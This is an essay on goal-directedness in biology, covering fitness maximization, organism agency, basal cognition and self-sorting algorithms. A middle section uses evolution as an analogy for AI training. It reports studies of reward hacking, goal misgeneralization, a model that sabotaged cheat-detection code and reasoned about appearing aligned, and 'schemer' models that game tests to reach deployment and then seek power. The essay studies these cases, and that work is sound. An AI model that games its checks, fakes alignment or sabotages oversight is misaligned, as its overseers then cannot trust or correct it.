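- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best available trait.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that both copies of a gene have an equal chance of reaching the offspring, and that a trait's fitness does not depend on how common it is. The 2002 version also excluded social interactions. When Grafen added them in 2006, he found that the links hold for inclusive fitness rather than for an individual's own number of offspring.

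The links are correct, but critics doubt that they show what Grafen wants, which is that evolution reaches a stable equilibrium when organisms are as fit as they can be. In the sickle-cell population at its peak, people differ in fitness, so there is scope for selection by Grafen's definition, yet no gene is changing in frequency. The definition counts genes that might exist, such as one that protects against malaria without causing anemia. If everyone had one copy of the sickle-cell variant, there would be neither scope nor potential, because everyone would be equally fit and nobody could do better. But the next generation would include many people with anemia. Birch concludes that the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium.

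Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, make the related objection that the links would still be true in a world where genetic obstacles almost always prevented the best trait from taking over, so the links cannot justify assuming that our world is different. Grafen acknowledges the sickle-cell problem but calls such cases exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask what basis he has for this, since interactions between genes are common. They suggest that the success of research that assumes maximization might be one, but then the support would come from that success and not from the links. They still think the links are useful as conditions that any good definition of fitness should meet.

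Another defense relies on the long run. In 1996 the biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before reaching its final one. The sickle-cell peak would be a temporary stop, which the population would leave if a mutation gave everyone who carried it protection without anemia. This could happen only if such a mutation arises and malaria remains a threat for long enough. Some populations may have no final stop. In side-blotched lizards, for example, three types keep replacing one another in a cycle.

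Whether organisms maximize their fitness is thus an empirical question, which biologists have to answer for particular traits. Birch suggests reversing the usual reasoning by starting from traits that do come close to an optimum. Biologists can then ask what must have been true of the population's genetics, mating and surroundings for selection to bring a trait that close, and look for independent evidence of those conditions.

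### When an organism's traits serve different ends

Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent is "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. An organism whose traits each evolved because of some advantage might still be a poor candidate for an agent, if the advantages went to different things. Functions do not require this unity, because a biologist can assign them one trait at a time. Okasha compares the difference between having functions and being an agent to the difference between a part of the brain, which processes visual information, and a person, who sees a car coming and steps aside.

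Genes within the same body can break this unity. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a variant of the X chromosome that disrupts the development of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males lose about half their sperm, and all their offspring are daughters. Suppose a normal male fathers 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X chromosome, and a male with the variant fathers only 70. All 70 inherit his X chromosome, so the variant can spread. But each gene copy on his non-sex chromosomes reaches about 35 offspring instead of 50. His courtship serves his reproduction, but his loss of sperm serves only the X chromosome and reduces his reproduction.

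Parasites can have a similar effect. Ants infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp their jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat them. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha says such an ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals, since its foraging still serves its own survival.

Okasha thinks organisms usually have enough unity to count as agents because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict, such as dividing chromosomes fairly between sperm or eggs. Researchers are still studying how organisms remain so coherent. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) use the term "the paradox of the organism" for the fact that living things seem to have a single purpose even though selfish genes and cancer cells can undermine them from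 within.

Wilson objects that Okasha states his condition too strictly. If a single trait that evolved for another reason destroyed unity of purpose, probably no organism would have that unity. People also have conflicting aims and are still agents. Wilson considers plants in which genes in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so these genes can still be passed on when pollen production stops. Okasha treats this male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why biologists could not say instead that the plant tolerates it.

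Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees. It seems best to judge it for the traits a biologist wants to explain, so the fruit fly can count as an agent in courtship but not in making sperm. For the plant, we can explain why the genes that cause its kind of sterility are in the mitochondria by considering what benefits mitochondrial genes. Saying that the plant tolerates its sterility is less helpful, because that would apply equally well to a gene on any chromosome.

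Biologists who treat genes as agents differ on what counts as a gene. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made it common to treat a gene variant, with all its copies in many bodies, as the agent. Gardner prefers to treat a single physical piece of DNA as the agent, because biologists describe conflicts between the genes an animal inherited from its mother and those it inherited from its father. The same variant may come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another, so only a particular copy can be on one side of such a conflict.

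### Whether evolution as a whole has a goal

Some biologists once thought that lineages have an innate tendency to evolve in a fixed direction, a hypothesis called orthogenesis. Wilhelm Haacke introduced the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularized it a few years later. Supporters pointed to apparently straight lines of descent in fossils, such as those of horses, and some thought that an inner trend could drive a species to extinction. Some supporters, including Eimer, looked for physical causes rather than a mysterious force. Most biologists gave up the idea in the twentieth century, when they combined genetics with natural selection and could explain such trends without an inner drive.

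Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot favor a variant because it will be useful later, or eliminate one because it will be harmful later. For example, flying white-throated rails from Madagascar settled on Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, and, with few predators to escape, evolved into birds that could not fly. Losing the ability to fly was an advantage in every generation until the sea covered the atoll and the flightless birds died out.

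Evolution can reach the same result repeatedly without foresight. Rails from Madagascar settled on Aldabra and became flightless, then drowned when the sea covered the island. After the sea fell, rails from Madagascar settled there again, and their descendants also became flightless. Field theorists would count this as goal-directed, and in their sense it may have been, because the lineage reached the same outcome from separate starts under the guidance of its surroundings. But the island's conditions favored flightlessness only while they lasted, and the drowning of the first population did not keep the second from becoming flightless.

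## Fitness as an analogy for training objectives

Natural selection favored traits that helped people's ancestors to reproduce, yet many people use contraception. Some AI safety researchers regard this as a warning about training. They argue as follows:

- Natural selection shaped humans by favoring traits that led to more surviving offspring.
- Humans do not generally aim to have as many surviving offspring as possible.
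- Training shapes a model by favoring whatever lowers a loss or raises a reward.
- Therefore, a trained model may not aim at low loss or high reward.

If this is right, developers cannot infer a model's goals just from what they trained it for. An online critique, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, discusses a stronger version of the argument, which concludes that AIs *will not* want to minimize their loss. The human case alone cannot support that conclusion. It shows that selection for an outcome does not always produce a creature that aims at that outcome, but it gives little indication of how often selection fails to do so.

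### From taste buds to trained models

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses the human case. Its title comes from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago, but today it leads them to eat ice cream even when they already eat too much.

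Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud from its structure and its consequences. The cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The structure is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want similar food again. The consequences now include overeating. Nothing in the sensor or the circuits refers to children. On the selected-effect account, the taste for sugar can therefore have the function of getting calories, even in a person who doesn't have the goal of reproducing.

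In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning. They asked what would happen if training produced a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer, its objective the mesa-objective, and the objective of its training the base objective. Humans are their main example from nature. As *Willpower, Human and Machine* explains, simple organisms have fixed responses, such as growing toward light, while more complicated animals have drives, such as hunger, and work out how to satisfy them. A hungry person might open a fridge to get a slice of cheese, though no gene specifies that action. A mesa-objective could match the base objective in every training situation and still differ from it elsewhere, as the desire for sex differs from the desire for children once contraception is available.

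Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they argue that someone who knew only how humans evolved could hardly have predicted that they would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Similarly, they argue, knowing how developers trained an AI would not reveal what it will want long afterward. This goes further than the argument above, because it implies that a model's goals will be unpredictable as well as different from its training objective. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book uses this analogy in place of evidence and offers no theory that data could refute.

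### What selected a system, what it represents and what it pursues

Three claims about an objective are easy to confuse:

- The objective selected the system, so it helps explain why the system is as it is.
- The system represents the objective, so something inside it stands for that objective.
- The system pursues the objective, so it acts to bring it about and adjusts when something gets in the way.

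Natural selection favored humans who reproduced successfully, but nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until 1964. Biologists now understand inclusive fitness well and still don't try to maximize their own.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why a drive toward fitness itself would have been hard to evolve. Early humans experienced food and pain, but nothing they saw revealed that DNA existed, so their genes would have had to supply a whole model of it. Quintin Pope, a critic of the analogy, adds that if no ancestor had the concept of fitness, none could have valued it more than others did, so selection would have had no variation to act on.

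A language model is different, because it can learn about its own training from text. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive fitness, and that Anthropic trains its models on a document describing the values it wants them to have. The human example therefore doesn't show what happens when a system can represent its objective from the start. But a system can represent an objective without pursuing it, just as a historian can explain Napoleon's ambitions without sharing them. A model can explain how its developers calculate reward without trying to get any.

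### Whether the human case fits

The evolution argument requires only that people have certain traits because those traits helped their ancestors reproduce. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* correctly objects that evolution has no goals, and selection does not reliably maximize fitness, but neither point weakens the argument much.

Many people want children, but few want as many as possible, and almost nobody tries to donate to a sperm bank. One could also reply that humans are a great reproductive success, since there are now more than eight billion of them, but that is a result of people's drives and doesn't show what people aim at.

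The comparison between natural selection and training is more open to question. Selection changes genes, which help to build a brain that learns from experience, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters that produce a model's behavior. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the training code that engineers write, a person's learning to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model.

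Byrnes was mainly predicting how people would build AI with general intelligence. He doubted that an automated search would do most of the design work and produce a system that could think after the search had stopped. Today's language models come close to being such a system, since gradient descent determines most of how they work and they can carry out long tasks with fixed parameters. But his comparison between training and a person's learning does not depend on that prediction.

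In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that prehistoric and modern people are like two models from separate training runs on different data, because each person learns from birth. On this view, contraception is not an example of a system trained in one environment behaving differently in another.

This is correct for much of what people learn to value, such as a football team, but less convincing for sexual desire or the taste for sugar. Those depend on inherited mechanisms that selection favored in earlier conditions. The mechanisms now operate in a world with contraceptives and ice cream, so they do resemble a finished product in a new setting.

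Pope was mainly arguing against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and that methods for aligning them will then fail. Human abilities did grow suddenly by evolutionary standards, but he thinks the reason was specific to evolution. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and in most species what it has learned is lost at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

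Pope argues that to repeat the sudden jump in human ability, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer training process, and leave it unsupervised. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes his account of evolutionary history, including the claim that what animals learn is lost when they die. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn from their elders how to crack nuts. In any case, a model could acquire unintended goals without a sudden jump in ability, so Pope's explanation of the jump doesn't settle what trained models will pursue.

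### Lifetime learning and selective breeding

Pope thinks that a person's learning is a much better guide than evolution to the goals of trained systems. This comparison is less alarming, because people tend to value things connected with their rewarding experiences. Someone who grew up happily with dogs probably doesn't want a world without them. But the comparison still supports the conclusion drawn from evolution, that a trained system may not pursue its training objective. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure and killed a member of their family, so they don't simply pursue whatever their brains' reward systems reinforce.

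Whether training is more like evolution or a person's learning is also debatable. *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* notes that a network has separate periods of training and use, while people keep learning, and that training a broadly capable model takes an internet's worth of text. A model's parameters stay fixed during use, like a genome, but they produce behavior directly, like a brain's connections.

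*Selective breeding as a better analogy* suggests comparing AI training to selective breeding, which also involves designers. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, as developers choose rewards and training tasks. Over roughly ten thousand years, dogs came to have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Developers have advantages over breeders, since gradient descent adjusts every parameter without waiting for a useful mutation.

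Breeding also shows the limits of choosing what to select for. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners who played with them more. A dog's good behavior in the conditions breeders provide is weak evidence of how it would behave with far greater abilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent shapes a model much more directly than natural selection shapes an organism, but they think this makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, too little to list what to say in every social situation. Genes that made people real friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends.

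Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model this large could learn a vast number of ways to sound friendly without actually becoming friendly.

This is a good reason not to infer friendliness from friendly conversation. It doesn't show that training will produce a hostile goal, because a model with many separate habits of friendly speech might have no overall goal. Gradient descent also favors simple solutions to some extent, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. So the disagreement is partly about whether training produces a few general motives or many local habits, and experiments can help answer that.

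### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart to fitness is reward. In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that trained systems do not generally try to get reward. Suppose trainers press a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as those that recognize trash and move the arm. It does not strengthen thoughts about the button if they did not contribute to the success.

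The robot may later learn that it would get reward by pressing the button itself. But by then it may care about putting trash away. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, which would be a reason not to press it.

Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training equally favors seeking reward, the object, and red things. Anyone who says that training must produce a reward-seeker has to explain why it would favor seeking reward over the other two.

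The argument depends on how a system learns. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. But these algorithms can respond differently when the reward changes. If engineers froze the game program that had learned to pick up a key and then stopped awarding points, it would still pick up the key. A planner that checked the current scoring rule before every move would stop picking it up, even though both programs choose actions by the reward they predict.

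Pretrained language models also weaken Turner's argument, as he acknowledged in 2025. These models learn about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons that a certain answer will score well, and the answer does, the reward strengthens that kind of reasoning.

Turner's claim differs from a denial of the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether designers can express goals as rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the hypothesis as the view that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Michael Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that, on a natural interpretation, a goal fits this description exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms, four from the standard theory of rational choice and one about time.

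One axiom requires a preference or a tie between any two outcomes, which excludes goals that treat happiness and justice as impossible to compare. Another, called independence, conflicts with choices that many people make. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a value of zero, these choices require:

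0.11 × value of $1 million > 0.10 × value of $5 million

0.10 × value of $5 million > 0.11 × value of $1 million

They cannot both be true, so no assignment of values to the amounts of money fits both choices. Even if the hypothesis held for every goal, it would show only that a designer could write each goal as a reward, and a system trained on that reward might still pursue something else.

In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposed treating reward as evidence about what is valuable, rather than as the thing to maximize. People can revise what they want by reasoning as well as by experience. For example, someone may want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without taking a bite. On this view, a system that tampered with its reward signal would only give itself bad evidence. This is a proposal for how to build a learning system, not a description of what ordinary reinforcement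 learning produces.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested whether trained agents can show what they called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin for a reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

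The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it less often.

In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Similarly, the human taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, and it has persisted now that sugar is plentiful.

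These experiments directly support the evolution argument's conclusion without assuming anything about how closely training resembles evolution. Training selected the agents for reward, but they behaved as if pursuing something that had merely accompanied it. However, the agents were small networks trained only on their games, so they had no way to learn that their designers cared about the coin, whereas a language model can often infer what its developers want.

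### When learning to cheat changes other behavior

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a language model that learned to exploit its rewards. The researchers gave a pretrained model additional documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that the grading software counted as success.

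The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of its misbehavior remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

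A technique called inoculation prompting was more effective. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on almost every task, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that cheating against instructions strengthens a general tendency to act badly, while cheating with permission strengthens a tendency to do what the instructions allow.

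The rewards and the cheating were nearly the same whether or not the models had permission to cheat, yet the models behaved very differently afterward. So a full record of which actions earned reward would not be enough to predict a model's later behavior. The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does in normal training.

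### Motives that earn the same reward

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several goals a trained system might pursue, including reward, things that correlated with reward during training, and broadly useful goals such as power. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain why the same training could favor all of them.

Mallen and Shlegeris's model concerns "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result. They use the word "motivation" only to predict behavior, and don't assume the network contains a separate part for each one.

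Suppose that a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and can be passed only with a wrong answer. A correct program passes nine tests and gets 5 from the reward model, for a total of 14. A program that gives the wrong answer only for the faulty test passes all ten and also gets 5, for a total of 15. The table shows how models with five different motives might act.

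| What the model seeks | Task with a faulty test | Truthful offer of reward for a harmful act | Likely behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Satisfies the faulty test | Accepts | Acts as if a reward might follow |
| Influence after training | Satisfies the faulty test | Refuses, to avoid being changed | Tries to look worth keeping |
| A long-term goal that requires power | Satisfies the faulty test | Refuses, to reach deployment | Seeks power when it is safe to do so |
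| A mixture of passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Satisfies the faulty test | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |
| What the developers intended | Keeps the program correct | Refuses | Does what the developers intended |

The first four motives all earn 15 points, so the reward on this task does not distinguish them. The intended motive earns only 14, so training works against it whenever the reward is faulty. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "schemer" for a model that seeks a long-term goal by getting itself deployed. Its goal could be almost anything, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to earn reward now.

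Training reinforces a motive only if it leads to rewarded actions, even when the motive is connected with reward. For example, a model's motive might be to get a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If its best method is to pass tests, training reinforces this motive. If it can edit the log file without changing the reward used in training, editing the file does not reinforce the motive.

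When several motives earn the same reward, other factors determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors implicit priors, by analogy with Bayesian reasoning, which combines a starting probability with new evidence. Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model is 20 times as likely to follow its developers' intentions as to seek reward. If training then favors seeking reward by a factor of 5, following intentions is still 4 times as likely. Many current models finish training without learning some ways to cheat that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

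Some of the priors favor different motives:

- A single general motive may take fewer parameters than many special rules, which favors seeking reward or scheming.
- Far more long-term goals than short-term ones would lead a model to earn reward, which favors scheming if all goals start out about equally likely.
- Reasoning from a distant goal takes extra steps, which favors seeking reward directly or following simple habits.
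- A schemer that only ever needs to earn reward may lose its unused long-term goal and become a reward-seeker.

No one knows how strong these factors are, so the model cannot yet predict which motive will prevail. It is more useful for finding observations that would distinguish between the motives. For example, a reward-seeker would accept the truthful offer in the table even if it knew that developers would then retrain it.

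Developers also use such tests to decide which models to release. This removes reward-seekers that reveal themselves, but it may keep schemers that recognize the test. As critics of the evolution analogy point out, developers can inspect and correct a model, which natural selection cannot do. But correction helps only if inspection lets developers distinguish good motives from other motives that also produce good test results.

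Training can also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. If passing faulty tests earns more reward, a model that wants to please its developers may conclude that this is what they want. The developers could then correct the model by convincing it that they want something else, but this would not work on a model that wanted the reward.

An unintended motive is not necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives hunger as an example of a motive that selection produced and that people can now satisfy cheaply. If a model wants reward, developers might do better to give it some than to make escaping their control its only way to get it. This would not work for a goal without a limit, such as making ever more paperclips.

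The behavioral selection model treats training as one overall process, but the order of events can matter. A model penalized early in training for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have succeeded. A May 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives. Culture also explains much of what people want, and models that keep memories and exchange messages could similarly develop new motives after training ends.

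## Agency in cells, tissues and organisms

When Okasha treats an organism as an agent, he means that its traits evolved to serve a single end. Some biologists and philosophers mean more than this. They make two claims, and one can accept either without the other:

- Organisms are agents, and their activity as agents helps explain how they develop and evolve.
- Goal-directedness exists at many scales, so cells and tissues pursue goals as well as animals.

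The philosopher Denis Walsh defended the claim about organisms in a 2015 book, and again in 2022 with the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek. The biologist Michael Levin, Pamela Lyon and others defend the claim about scales. They study basal cognition, their term for abilities such as memory and decision-making in living things without brains.

### Organisms that shape their own development

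Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, follows Walsh in defining an agent by its goals, its repertoire and its affordances. The repertoire is the range of things the agent could do, and affordances are what its surroundings offer, given its goals and repertoire. Soft soil is an affordance for a squirrel, which buries acorns, but not for an acorn woodpecker, which stores them in holes in trees. An agent favors the actions in its repertoire that lead to its goals in the present conditions.

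A goat that the anatomist E. J. Slijper described in 1942 shows how this might matter for evolution. It was born without working forelegs and learned to hop on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles grew into unusual shapes that suited hopping, though selection had never favored upright goats. If many goats had to live this way, selection could later favor genes that made the new build develop more reliably, so the genetic change would follow the animals' own response. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh argue that biologists who start from genes tend to overlook such cases.

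Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, adds that an agent pursues a way of life, which unifies the many things it does between birth and death. On this view, an artifact has a function only because it contributes to some agent's goal, so treating organisms as artifacts gets the explanation backwards.

### Bacteria and Stentor

The evidence for goals at small scales begins with bacteria that swim toward food. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed bacteria into a solution with more food in it. Although the food was equally concentrated everywhere, the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming toward food. They must therefore compare concentrations over time. Later experiments showed that *E. coli* compares the concentration over roughly the last second with that over the three seconds before it. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019)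 describes this as an early form of memory that lets the cell anticipate what lies ahead.

In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, responds to repeated irritation with a series of different actions. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Jennings was opposing the influential view of Jacques Loeb, who explained such behavior as direct reactions to forces like light and gravity. A failed attempt to repeat Jennings's work later discredited it, but that attempt used a different species.

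In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena squirted plastic beads at anchored cells of Stentor roeselii, the species Herbert Jennings had studied, and filmed them. A cell typically bent away, then reversed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw in food), then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Individual cells varied a good deal and often skipped steps. The choice between contracting again and letting go appeared to be random, with even odds. If so, about one cell in sixteen would still be attached after four such choices.

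The cell's response to the same beads thus depended on what it had already done, unlike a fixed reflex. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how *Stentor* can also learn to ignore a harmless touch. But a simple mechanism that moves to the next action whenever irritation continues would also produce this sequence of responses to the beads. The experiment shows that the cell has several ways of escaping, but does not show whether anything inside it represents escape.

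### Displaced faces and second heads

Levin's best-known experiments concern the growth of bodies. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had misplaced facial organs. They photographed the tadpoles over several months and measured the shape and position of each structure. The jaws and gill arches moved toward their normal places, along paths they do not take in normal development. A fixed set of movements would have left the faces abnormal.

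Tadpoles do not correct every craniofacial defect. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) examines defects that persist, and notes that earlier work left it unclear how a tadpole detects a defect.

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a piece. Their cells exchange ions and small molecules through channels called gap junctions, which helps set the pattern of voltages across the body. Nestor Oviedo and colleagues used a drug to block these channels briefly in pieces of the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, and some pieces grew a head at each end. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that when researchers later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues, the worms grew two heads again.

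In a 2017 study, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues kept pieces of worm for three days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, and nearly all the others looked normal. When the researchers then cut the normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of those pieces also grew two heads. The worms' voltage pattern had changed although their anatomy had not, and a treatment that reversed the voltage change restored normal regrowth.

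Octanol does not alter the worms' DNA and becomes undetectable within hours of washing, according to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015). In that study, octanol made another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, grow heads shaped like those of other species. The heads returned to their normal shape within weeks, so not every disturbance creates a lasting new endpoint.

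The two-headed worms are a problem for Mayr's idea that a genetic program specifies the endpoint of development, because worms with the same genes reliably rebuild different bodies. Levin thinks the voltage pattern stores the shape of the body that the cells work to build. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), he compares growth to navigating a space of possible shapes. He thinks this ability came before the ability of animals with brains to navigate ordinary space.

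### How large a goal is, and how to test for one

Levin compares agents by how far the states they work toward extend in space and time. He calls the boundary of these states a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another. A tick has a tiny cone. A dog remembers a good deal but cannot work toward what will happen next month in the next town, whereas people plan for the whole planet and for times after their own deaths. Seeing a distant star does not enlarge a person's cone, because the person is not trying to change the star.

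Levin uses the measure to explain cancer. Cells that exchange signals maintain organs much larger than themselves, for up to a century. If a cell loses contact with its neighbors, it may maintain only its own survival and growth, and the rest of the body becomes part of its environment. This suggests that electrical signals alone could start or stop the process. Levin cites experiments in which changing the voltage of certain cells made normal pigment cells in tadpoles spread like a cancer. In others, a different voltage change kept human cancer genes from producing tumors.

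The time dimension is hard to measure because working toward a near state for a long time can be mistaken for working toward a distant one, which alone requires anything like foresight. A thermostat may keep a room warm for thirty years, but it responds only to the present temperature. A cell that helps maintain a liver for decades may likewise respond only to present conditions.

To decide whether a system has goals, Levin (2022) looks at what it takes to change its behavior. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* arranges systems by the least laborious way to do this. One has to rebuild the parts of a mechanical clock, but can reset a thermostat, train a pigeon, or give a person a reason. A trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons. Levin denies that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or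 cold, because that idea adds no predictions to those of basic physics.

A claim about goals is a hypothesis, which succeeds if it allows better prediction and control than its rivals. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, count a thermostat as a very simple agent, but not a piece of granite. They think a large result from a small intervention is a good sign of having found the right level. For example, a 24-hour treatment led frogs to regrow a leg over a year and a half.

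A small cause with a large effect is weak evidence of a goal by itself, since one push can topple a long row of dominoes. The evidence for a goal comes from corrections, which are the persistence and plasticity that Nagel described. The tadpole's jaw reaches its place by a new route, while a row of dominoes stops at a gap. Levin and Resnik go further than Nagel by saying that a goal exists whenever the tools of goal-based science work well on a system. But whether those tools work depends partly on the user's skill, and it is odd to say that a worm would lose its goals if biologists became better at chemistry.

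### Lists that sort themselves

Levin's group has also applied the method to code. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024), Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin studied short programs that put numbers in order. Normally a central procedure moves the numbers. In their version, each number followed its own rule, such as swapping places with the next number if that one was smaller. They also made some numbers "defective", so they could not move.

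The lists tolerated defective numbers better than the usual programs did. The lists sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered, which the researchers called delayed gratification, and with some rules this happened more as the number of defects increased. When numbers in the same list followed different rules, those with the same rule clustered for a time, although none of the rules took into account which rule other numbers followed.

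But how far a list moves away from its goal can depend on the measure of order used. The table follows one list of four numbers that sorts itself by swapping neighbors.

| List | Neighboring pairs in order | Pairs of any kind out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The list gets worse before it gets better when order is measured by neighboring pairs, but it improves at every step when order is measured by all pairs, so there is no loss in exchange for a later gain. The temporary worsening increases with defective numbers, which is better evidence of a response to obstacles. But defective numbers also change which swaps are possible, so one would expect them to change the path.

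The gathering of like numbers is even weaker evidence of a goal, because it could be a by-product of sorting. To rule that out, researchers would have to scatter a group and see whether it re-formed by another route.

The study supports Levin's advice to disturb even systems that seem fully understood, because the researchers found behavior that few programmers would have predicted. But calling that behavior a competency adds little, since a few lines of code are enough to predict every swap, and nobody has to train or persuade the numbers. By the standard Levin applies to the thermos, the list should be near the bottom of his scale. Counting the study as evidence of basal intelligence would make the method too permissive, because it would mean taking surprising behavior as a sign of a goal.

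### What the critics reject

In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that the idea of organisms as agents has produced no research program. In their view, biological goal-directedness is just adaptation. Natural selection explains why organisms have it, and feedback mechanisms explain how it works. A few animals with complex brains also represent goals, but yeast, ferns and mammals share nothing that only agency could explain.

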